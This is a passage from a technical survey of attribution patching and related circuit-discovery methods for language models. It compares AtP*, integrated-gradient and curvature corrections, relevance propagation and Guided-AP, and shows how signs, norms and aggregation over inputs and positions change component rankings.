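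The measure of success was the total computation, in forward passes, needed to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. This includes computing the estimates and patching components in order of estimated effect until all K are found. Even a perfect ranking would require K passes. Without any ranking, finding all K with certainty requires patching every component, and Pythia-12B has about 5 million neuron activations on the seven-token city prompt.

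The results are curves for each model and set of prompts, not one overall speed-up. AtP* improved on plain attribution patching mainly by finding the last few important components. When Kramár and colleagues required a method to find only 90% of the top components, the curves showed that AtP*'s remaining false negatives were a small minority. However, GradDrop requires extra computation at the start, which made AtP* look worse than the softmax repair alone on a summary measure that gives weight to finding just the first few components. Both versions were only somewhat less effective on the random pair of prompts, so they do not seem to need carefully matched prompts to work well.

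Cancellation also tends to depend on the particular pair, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend attribution patching with only the softmax repair for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These recommendations come from noising experiments on one family of models. On the IOI set, AtP* did notably worse in the denoising direction, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why. They judged the methods by how well they ranked components, not by how accurately they estimated the size of each effect.

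The version for edges keeps the softmax repair but leaves out GradDrop. Two cancelling routes out of a component are separate edges with separate scores, so there is less for GradDrop to fix. The softmax repair takes more computation for edges, because each edge into a query or key needs its own recalculation.

### Bounding what the search has missed

AtP* can still miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore use subsampling to set an upper limit on the effect of anything outside the top-scoring group, which contained 1,024 components in their tests:

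1. Build a random set by including each component with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%.
2. Patch the whole set at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat with many new sets.
4. For each component, take the average change in the runs that included it and subtract the average in the runs that did not.

The difference estimates the component's patch effect, and every run contributes to the estimates for all components. Welch's t-test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or larger. The bound is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every component outside the top group, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. Testing thousands of components does not require the usual correction for multiple tests, because if some component's effect exceeds θ, the bound can be wrong only if the test wrongly rules out that component's effect.

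In one experiment, the bound detected the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where no large component had been missed, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. For a large set of prompts, this check takes much less compute than verifying all 1,024 top components on every pair.

The main assumption is that effects are roughly additive. In the earlier example M = 2a + ab, patching a alone changes the metric by −3, but patching a after b changes it by −5. If p is 3%, b is in 3% of the sets that contain a, so the method estimates the effect of a as −3.06 on average. The bias is p times the total interaction with other components. This bias is small here, but it could be large for a component that interacts with thousands of others in the same direction.

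The t-test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, as an alternative that may be more reliable but needs more computation. The bound covers only the effect of patching one component at a time, averaged over the chosen prompts. It cannot reveal a component whose backup takes over when it is patched, or one that matters only on a rare prompt.

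### Evidence from other models

In GPT-2 on the IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest patch effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads in that ranking would discard it. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to curvature in the network downstream of the component, which the softmax repair corrects only at the first step.

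The overall rankings were still informative. Across the models and tasks that Zhang and Wang tested, the Kendall rank correlation between attribution scores and patch effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Ignoring ties, this means the scores put 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the right order.

A gradient can also miss the same component across prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts does not remove a recurring error, so they patched components exactly on a few prompts, recorded the gradient estimate's typical error for each one and used it to correct later averages. On a factual completion task, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

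A version of the method for a single prompt patches a small sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates and adds it to every unverified estimate. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same amount of computation was used to verify the largest estimates. But adding the same number to all the unverified estimates leaves their order unchanged, so this step does little to single out a missed component.

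Nanda suspected that LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each component receives it, caused the poor estimates for the full stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing ordinary GPT-2 small with two fine-tuned versions, one without LayerNorm and one with it. The estimates were about equally inaccurate in all three models, so LayerNorm is probably not the main cause.

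The reliability of attribution patching can differ greatly even between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the type of perturbation with the largest positive estimate actually had a negative effect.

### Does attribution patching fail at convergence?

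*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), by independent researcher Jordan McCann, reports the least favorable result for gradient-based attribution. Attribution scores were often negatively correlated with measured effects in models trained to convergence, the point at which further training barely improves them.

McCann trained five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 parameters, to track nested brackets of three types. For each model's ten components, McCann measured how much mean ablation changed the loss (the error that training minimises) and compared the change with the first-order estimate. The correlations for the five models were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585. The same comparison with integrated gradients gave correlations above 0.999 in all five.

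A second test mean-ablated each of the six layers in one copy of Pythia-70m in turn. Ablating a layer raised the loss by between 5.10 and 6.04, but the gradient-based estimates were between 0.01 and 0.37. The correlation between the estimates and the measured increases was 0.05.

The estimates were nearly useless in this setting, but these results are only weak evidence of a negative relationship. With ten components, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the five models reaches that threshold, and the average correlation is −0.07. The five models are also not fully independent, because four of them used the first one's input and output weights. Pythia-70m has only six data points, and the measured effects are so similar that even a good estimate might rank them incorrectly.

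McCann attributes the problem to gradients being small and noisy near a minimum of the loss, which the pruning researchers had also found. When the metric is the loss averaged over training data, we have a more specific reason to expect failure. Zero-ablating a component reduces the scale of its output from 1 to 0, and training can also change that scale by adjusting the component's output weights. At convergence, no small change to those weights lowers the average loss, so the slope with respect to the scale is zero however important the component is. Mean ablation also adds a constant to the output. The same argument covers this constant if the component has a trained bias, as Pythia's layers do but the bracket models' components do not.

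This argument doesn't apply to a logit difference on matched prompts, because training does not minimise that quantity. It also doesn't apply to the loss on a single pair, where the score need not be zero, as Molchanov and colleagues noted for pruning. Kramár and colleagues used the loss on matched pairs and obtained useful rankings from fully trained Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang's positive correlations for individual heads also come from trained models.

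The size of the intervention may also matter. Mean-ablating one layer of Pythia-70m raised the loss from 3.1 to between 8.2 and 9.2, not far below the 10.8 from a uniform guess over its vocabulary. A linear estimate is likely to be poor for such a large change at any stage of training. Repeating the test on earlier checkpoints, with the same components and replacements, would help separate the effect of convergence from that of the intervention's size.

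## Correcting the estimate with paths, relevance rules and curvature

Attribution scores can be very inaccurate when the slope of the metric changes during a patch. Researchers have tried averaging the slope along a path between the two activations, changing how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations, and adding a term for the curvature of the metric. Some of these corrections bring the score closer to the patch effect, while others estimate a different quantity that can still be useful for building circuits.

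### Integrating along one component's path

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to score the inputs of a network. The method replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line. For a single component, with f(a) as the metric when its activation is a, the formula is:

score = (a_end − a_start) · (average of ∇f(a) along the line from a_start to a_end)

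The integral of the gradient along the line from a_start to a_end equals f(a_end) − f(a_start), the exact patch effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. If several inputs move along the line together, each receives a share of the change in the output, and the shares add up to the whole change, a property called completeness.

A program can only sample the slope at a limited number of points. For the sigmoid that goes from 10 to −10, five equal steps have their midpoints at 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8. The average slope at these points is 0.057, and multiplying it by the input change of −20 gives −1.14. With ten midpoints the estimate is −0.998, close to the true −0.9999. The five-step estimate depends heavily on where the samples fall, because the point at 0 alone contributes −1.00. Sampling at 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6 instead gives −0.86.

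However, integrating along a single component's path saves no computation over exact patching. Every sample needs a forward and a backward pass with the component set to an intermediate value, while one forward pass with the component set to its final value gives the exact answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten samples per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that the integration takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Integrating head by head is therefore mainly useful as a reference for other gradient methods.

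### Moving everything at once

Integration becomes affordable when all the components move together, because every component can then use the same few backward passes. But this changes what the scores measure. In the earlier example, the metric was M = 2a + ab, with a going from 1 to 0 and b going from 1 to 3:

| Path | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component moves alone | −3 | +2 | −1 |
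| Both move together | −4 | +1 | −3 |

On the joint path, the average gradient with respect to a is 4, because b averages 2 along the way, and the average gradient with respect to b is 0.5. The scores are −4 and +1, which add up to the true joint effect of −3. The joint path splits the interaction of −2 equally between the two components.

The score of −4 incorrectly predicts the effect of patching *a* alone. It may still be a better guide for building a circuit, since testing a circuit means replacing everything outside it at once.

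Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied a joint path to edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and store every component's output.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two inputs, starting with 20% clean and 80% corrupted, and run the model on the blend.
3. Run a backward pass and store the gradient at every component's input.
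4. Repeat with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean embeddings.
5. For each edge, multiply the change in the upstream output by the average of the five gradients at the downstream input.

With m blends in place of five, the formula is:

score of edge U → D = (U's output on the corrupted input − U's output on the clean input) · (average, over the m blends, of the gradient with respect to D's input)

The number of passes grows with m but not with the number of edges. Zhang and Wang timed the method on GPT-2 small at 4.9 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain edge attribution patching.

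Completeness holds exactly for the embeddings but not for edges inside the network, because only the embeddings move in a straight line. The model recomputes later activations from each blend of embeddings, so they can follow a curved path, but the formula multiplies by the difference between their endpoints. Marks and colleagues instead interpolated the components' outputs, which takes more computation as the model gets deeper. According to Hanna and colleagues, the two versions perform similarly.

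Blending also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric, because its gradient is generally nonzero on the blends.

### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They selected circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges and replaced the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted inputs.

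EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as the plain method's on every task. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task requires.

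EAP-IG improved the results without making the estimates more accurate overall. It generally identified the top 50 or fewer edges better than the plain method, and its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact patch effects (above 0.8 on every task). Its total error against those effects was not consistently lower, and the plain method ranked the full set of edges more accurately, but most edges are irrelevant to any circuit.

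Comparisons between these circuits and circuits built from exact patch effects gave mixed results. On IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact effects quickly gave circuits above 0.8. On a task about categories, such as recognising that diamonds are gems, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact effects did not. A method that only approximated individual patch effects should not outperform the exact effects, so EAP-IG was probably capturing something else here. Hanna and colleagues warn that its circuit may have reached full performance by leaving out heads that make the model worse at the task.

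A straight path can also lie mostly in regions where the slope is almost zero. In the sigmoid example, two of the ten midpoints supply 79% of the estimate. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path designed to avoid these saturated regions. With 99.2% of edges removed, its circuits scored 1.4 to 14.2 percentage points higher than EAP-IG's across four tasks, but EAP-IG's scored up to 1.1 points higher at some larger circuit sizes.

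### Relevance instead of gradients

Path methods need several backward passes because they collect ordinary gradients at several points. Another approach is to run one backward pass with different rules. Relevance patching (RelP), which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this formula:

score of A = (relevance coefficient of A) · (change in A's activation)

The coefficient replaces the gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output backwards while keeping the total the same at every layer.

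A rule that conserves the total can be more accurate than the gradient for complete removal but less accurate for a small patch. Suppose that y = x² and x = 3, so y = 9. The slope is 6, but a conserving rule needs a coefficient of 9/3 = 3 to pass exactly 9 back to x. If x falls to 0, y changes by −9. The coefficient correctly predicts 3 × (−3) = −9, while the slope predicts −18. If x falls only to 2, y changes by −5, and the slope's prediction of −6 is closer than the coefficient's −3.

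Li and Subramani ran RelP and EAP-IG on the same examples and found that their component scores were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. They also measured circuit overlap, defined as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They tested whole circuits by ablation but did not compare individual scores with patch effects, so their results do not establish which method's scores are more accurate.

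### Attention that moves elsewhere

Joakim Edin and colleagues developed GIM to correct a bias that arises when softmax redistributes attention. Suppose an attention head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both have a value of 4. The head's output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Lowering one position's attention score moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 4. The gradient with respect to either position's score is that position's weight times the difference between its value and the head's output, or 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. But lowering both scores moves the weight to a third position, and if that position's value is 0, the output falls to 0.

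This is a different problem from saturation. The gradient of zero correctly predicts the effect of changing either score alone, but it doesn't show that the two positions matter jointly. Zhang and Wang describe GIM as removing the redistribution term from the softmax's backward pass. In the example, this would leave a gradient of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for each score. GIM also changes how gradients pass through normalisation layers. Like attribution patching, it needs only one backward pass.

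Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM predicts the effect of patching individual heads. Their main measure was the average error on the five heads with the largest patch effects, as a percentage of the range of all the effects. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 54.71% with GIM and 18.07% with attribution patching. On a factual task in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM recovered 24.4% of the top five heads, compared with 46.2% for attribution patching.

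GIM was designed to improve the faithfulness of circuits made of edges. The softmax example suggests why this can conflict with accuracy on individual heads, since GIM credits each of the two positions with an effect that appears only when both change. The result may also depend on the error measure. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

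### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own correction estimates the effect of patching one component. It keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion, which attribution patching drops:

corrected score = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation's entries. The quantity δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch.

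The full Hessian H would be very large, but the formula needs only its product with δ. A first backward pass computes the gradient. The dot product of the gradient with δ is a single number, and a second backward pass from that number gives Hδ. On Pythia-410M, the correction increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

The curvature of a neuron's own activation function has a simple formula, but it leaves out everything that happens later in the network. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local value, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the local value produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

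A single second-order step barely improves the estimate for the saturated sigmoid, because the slope and curvature are both tiny at the starting point. The curvature term adds −0.0091 to the original −0.0009, giving about −0.01, which is eleven times the first estimate but only 1% of the true change.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

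multi-step score = Σ over the K steps of [gradient · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H (δ/K)]

If the curvature varies smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². With five steps, the sigmoid estimate becomes −0.86 and takes ten backward passes. Integrated gradients with ten midpoints reaches −0.998 in the same number of passes.

The results on real models were better than this example suggests. The table gives the error on the top five heads:

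| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

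On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error on IOI, but on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled it. Zhang and Wang explain that activations change so much in Pythia-410M that a second-order expansion overshoots, and that dividing the patch into smaller steps prevents this.

The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Along a single head's path, both integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should approach the exact patch effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma-2-2B they agree to within 0.1 points, yet both have errors of about 40%. If too few steps were the cause, two such different methods would be unlikely to agree so closely. Part of the error may come from another source, such as a difference between the patch they model and the one used for the exact measurement.

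The gains also depend on the kind of component. The correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons measured before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after it, because the rest of the network responded almost linearly. For sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small, the correction removed more than 80% of the error. But the original scores already correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the exact effects, so the correction could hardly improve the ranking.

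### Flagging unreliable scores

The same curvature term can indicate which scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇f · δ|)

Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. A value near 1 means that the curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. Their procedure, called Screen–Flag–Fix, has three steps:

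1. Score every component with attribution patching.
2. Compute R and flag the components above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Correct the flagged components and keep the original scores for the rest.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small on IOI. The head has an R of 1.32, and the correction raises its score from 0.174 to 0.404. This moves it from 27th place to 12th, though its score is still well below its true effect of 0.765. With a threshold of 0.1, the procedure achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head with 28% of the computation.

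On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the scores with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The flag was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

When the sigmoid's input starts at 10, R is about 10. A value this high correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, even though the correction recovers only 1% of the change. But R can also be small when the error is large. When the input goes from 0 to 10, attribution patching overestimates the change fivefold. The curvature at 0 is zero, so R is zero too, and the procedure would keep the estimate.

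Computing R requires δᵀHδ, and half of that number is the one-step correction. Anyone who has computed R for every component can therefore correct them all with almost no further computation. Flagging gives the claimed saving only when the next step takes more computation, such as a multi-step correction or exact patching.

### The cost of isolating one component

Zhang and Wang argue that their method scales to large models because two backward passes can produce corrections for all the components at once. But the result then includes interactions. If every component's change enters the Hessian-vector product, the correction for component i is:

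½ δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = ½ (δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ over all other components j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ)

Only the first term in the brackets is part of the effect of patching i alone. In the example M = 2a + ab, that term is zero for both components, so the original scores of −3 and +2 are exact. The combined correction subtracts 1 from each and gives −4 and +1, the same scores as the joint path.

These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues measured them for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with other heads was 77 times its own curvature. They also tried multiplying each component's change by a random sign, +1 or −1, and averaging over several trials. This cancels the interaction terms on average, but large interactions still make the result noisy.

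Isolating each component avoids the interactions but can take more computation than exact patching. In one test, a single Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, so it saves time only if it covers many heads at once.

Guided-AP, also from Zhang and colleagues, learns corrections from a few exact patches and uses no second derivatives. For a single prompt, it bases its shared correction on the median error of 64 neurons per layer, drawn equally from eight groups that cover the range of attribution scores. It uses another 192 exact patches to check the largest scores. The sample for the correction needs to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

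They timed the methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The curvature and path methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest scores. The error is the sum of the absolute errors as a share of the sum of the absolute effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the largest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
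| One curvature step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five curvature steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight samples | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five curvature steps took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods, though this error measure favors methods that shift thousands of small estimates. Verifying the largest scores was already almost perfect for finding the ten most important neurons.

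Guided-AP's corrections from earlier prompts are less reliable. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, they increased the error of the average effects by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads on the prompts where the heads' scores ranked highest, and the errors there may not be typical. Where the corrections did help, they project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used.

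The following table compares what the methods estimate and how much computation they need for one pair of inputs. For every method except activation patching, the amounts exclude the initial runs that store the activations.

| Method | What the score estimates | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Exact effect of patching one component | One forward pass per component |
| Attribution patching | The same effect, from the slope at one end | One backward pass in total |
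| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | The same effect, exact with enough samples | One forward and one backward pass per sample, for every component |
| EAP-IG | An edge's contribution as the whole input changes | One forward and one backward pass per blend, usually five |
| EAP-GP | The same contribution along a path that avoids saturation | Gradients at several points on the path |
| RelP | A component's share of the output under a conservation rule | One modified backward pass |
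| GIM | An edge's importance without softmax redistribution | One modified backward pass |
| Curvature correction, isolated | Effect of patching one component, to second order | Two backward passes per component and step |
| Curvature correction, all together | The same effect plus half of each pairwise interaction | Two backward passes per step |
| Guided-AP, single prompt | Effect of patching one component, with a shared correction | One backward pass plus 256 exact patches per layer |

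## How signs, norms and scales change the ranking

Even a perfectly accurate method gives each component a signed score at every token position of every input. To rank components, a researcher must reduce these scores to one number per component, and the choice of reduction can reverse the ranking.

### Three components and five rankings

Suppose three components have these scores on four inputs, with one token position per input:

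- A: 1, −1, 1, −1
- B: 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3
- C: 2, 0, 0, 0

| Reduction | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Root mean square | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | A and C tie, then B |
| Maximum absolute value | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | C, A, B |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.125 | A, B, C |

The signed mean estimates how much patching the component on every input would change the average metric. It is right for predicting average performance, but it gives A a score of zero even though A affects every input. The mean absolute value gives the typical size of the effect, whatever its direction.

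The root mean square gives more weight to large effects. Its square equals the square of the signed mean plus the variance of the scores, so A's root mean square comes entirely from variance and B's entirely from the mean. Ranking by the maximum finds components that matter a lot on at least one input, which helps when searching for rare behaviour. But a single bad estimate can put a component at the top of the ranking, and adding more inputs can raise its maximum but never lower it.

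The power mean covers most of these as special cases:

power mean = (average of |score|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the mean absolute value, with p = 2 it is the root mean square, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Powers below 1 favour effects that are spread over many inputs. As p approaches 0, |score|^p approaches 1 for every nonzero score, so the average inside the brackets approaches the share of inputs on which the component has any effect. (Training penalties that try to keep few components active use powers below 1 for the same reason.)

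The exponent p determines how a rare component compares with a common one. If a component has an effect of size s on a fraction r of inputs and none elsewhere, its power mean is s · r^(1/p). To tie with a component whose effect is 1 on every input, a component that acts on 1% of inputs needs an effect of 10 under the root mean square, 100 under the mean absolute value, 10,000 with p = 0.5, and only 1 under the maximum. Reporting both the frequency and the average effect when the component is active avoids having to choose how to weigh one against the other. For C these are 25% and 2.

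### When to drop the sign

Published methods differ mainly in whether they take absolute values before or after averaging over inputs. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of its scores. For A, the true contribution is 0, but the estimate would be 1 even if every score were accurate.

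They chose this mismatch to avoid false negatives. Suppose a component's true effects on two inputs are +5 and −4, which average 0.5. If the gradient gives +5 and −5, the signed average is zero and the component disappears from the ranking, while the mean absolute value is still 5. They measured how often effects cancel with this formula:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of absolute effects)

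The ratio is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation across the IOI prompts in Pythia models, but they did not test how much the order of operations changes the search.

Syed and colleagues average the "absolute attribution score" over prompt pairs, which Kramár and colleagues interpret as taking the absolute value on each pair before averaging. The wording could also mean averaging the signed scores first, which would move A from first place to last.

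Marks and colleagues average signed effects over examples before taking the absolute value. When all the sentences follow one template, they average each feature's effect separately at each position. For other text, they sum each feature's effects over positions within each example, then average over examples. They compare the absolute value of the result with a threshold, so any threshold above zero would exclude A. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, also sums over positions and averages over inputs before sorting the edges.

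Some researchers keep the sign of the effect when selecting features. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* looks for features that make a later feature more active, so it keeps a feature only if its signed effect exceeds 0.4. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* instead applies a threshold to the absolute effect. It studies garden-path sentences, whose openings tempt readers into the wrong grammatical structure, and its circuits include both features that favour the tempting continuation and features that oppose it, one group of which a signed threshold would have removed.

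A signed ranking also depends on the order of subtraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, so a positive score marks an edge that supports the behaviour. Syed and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which gives such edges negative scores. Replacing the logit difference with the loss reverses the sign again. Someone who takes the highest scores without checking the convention could build a circuit from the edges that most hinder the behaviour.

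Ignoring the sign of the scores can also affect how well a method does in a comparison. When Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG and plain EAP against exact patch effects, they ranked edges by absolute value. A score with the right size but the wrong sign therefore doesn't affect the ranking, though it lowers the linear correlation they also measured.

### Adding up over token positions

The same problem arises within a single input. Suppose component D scores +3 at one position and −2.9 at another, while component E scores +0.5 at both. E ranks above D if we add the scores and then take the absolute value (1 versus 0.1), but below D if we take absolute values before adding (1 versus 5.9).

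The signed sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of patching the component at every position at once. The sum of absolute values is between one and two times the largest estimated effect of patching any subset of positions, so although it does not correspond to any one patch, it is a reasonable way to find components that matter somewhere in the prompt.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges in GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. One ranking took the absolute value of the score at each position before summing over positions, and the other summed the signed scores first and then took the absolute value. Of the top 1% of edges in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same reduction to different subsets of the data, and the top 1% differed by only 3.9%.

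Summing also favours edges with small scores at many positions. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions has a sum of 1.5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 1 at a single position. Taking the maximum over positions reverses their order. When Haklay and colleagues replaced the sum of absolute scores with the maximum, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.6% in the control. For the top 10%, both reductions still changed about 12% of the edges, compared with just over 2% in the controls.

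They avoid both problems by giving each edge a separate score at each position. Positions must then correspond between prompts, which is difficult when the prompts have different lengths. They therefore divide each prompt into spans by role, so that the subject "war" in one prompt matches the subject "Black Plague" in another. They add up the signed scores within each span, then average these sums over examples, keeping their signs. This prevents scores from cancelling across spans, but they can still cancel within a span or across examples.

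Converting edge scores into component scores involves the same choice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes summing the absolute scores of all edges that touch a component. If a component's two outgoing routes have effects of +1.00 and −0.95, this rule adds 1.95 to its score, although patching the whole component changes the metric by only 0.05.

### What a gradient norm measures

Without a corrupted input, there is no change in activation to multiply by the gradient. One alternative is to rank components by the size of the gradient itself, which requires a way to turn a list of numbers into a single size. The usual choice is an L_p norm:

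‖g‖_p = (|g₁|^p + |g₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

The Lₚ norm is the power mean with a sum in place of the average. L₁ is the sum of absolute values, L₂ is the ordinary length of a vector, and L∞ is the largest absolute entry. For p below 1, Lₚ is a quasi-norm, because the size of a sum of vectors can exceed the sum of their sizes. With p = 0.5, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4.

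Each norm of the gradient corresponds to a different kind of perturbation. Suppose that someone may change an activation by any δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. To first order, the metric changes by g · δ. For p above 1, the largest possible change follows in four steps:

1. Give each entry of δ the same sign as the matching entry of g, so that every product is positive.
2. Divide the budget between the entries. Increasing |δᵢ| slightly raises the metric at a rate of |gᵢ| and raises the sum of p-th powers at a rate of p|δᵢ|^(p−1). At the optimum, the ratio of these rates is the same for every entry, because otherwise shifting some of the budget would help. So |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)).
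3. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, which makes 1/(p−1) equal to q − 1. Using the whole budget then gives |δᵢ| = ε|gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).
4. Multiply each |δᵢ| by |gᵢ| and add up the products.

The result is:

largest first-order change in the metric = ε · ‖g‖_q

The norms L_p and L_q are called dual to each other. The result also holds at the two extremes, where p = 1 pairs with q = ∞ and p = ∞ with q = 1. The table applies it to two components with gradients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1):

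| Perturbations that count as equally large | Most effective perturbation | Norm of the gradient | Size of (3, 0, 0, 0) | Size of (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total absolute change (p = 1) | Change only the entry with the steepest slope | L∞ | 3 | 1 |
| Same length (p = 2) | Move in the direction of the gradient | L₂ | 3 | 2 |
| Same largest change in any entry (p = ∞) | Change every entry by the maximum | L₁ | 3 | 4 |

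Ranking by the L₁ norm puts the second component first, and the other two norms put it last. Choosing a gradient norm therefore means choosing which perturbations count as equally large. Setting p below 1 for the perturbation gives the same L∞ gradient norm as p = 1, because the best strategy is still to put the whole perturbation on the entry with the steepest slope.

A gradient norm measures the effect of the worst possible perturbation, which may look nothing like the difference between two real inputs. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient. The worst perturbation therefore changes the metric about 28 times as much as a typical random one of the same length.

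*MIB* also tests information flow routes, a method that uses norms without gradients. It scores an edge by how much the L₁ norm of the downstream component's input would shrink without the upstream component's output. If the norm would grow, the edge gets zero. The method then scales the scores of all edges into a component so that they add up to 1. The formula contains no metric, so a large contribution ranks high even if it is unrelated to the behaviour under study.

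### Rescaling activations and metrics

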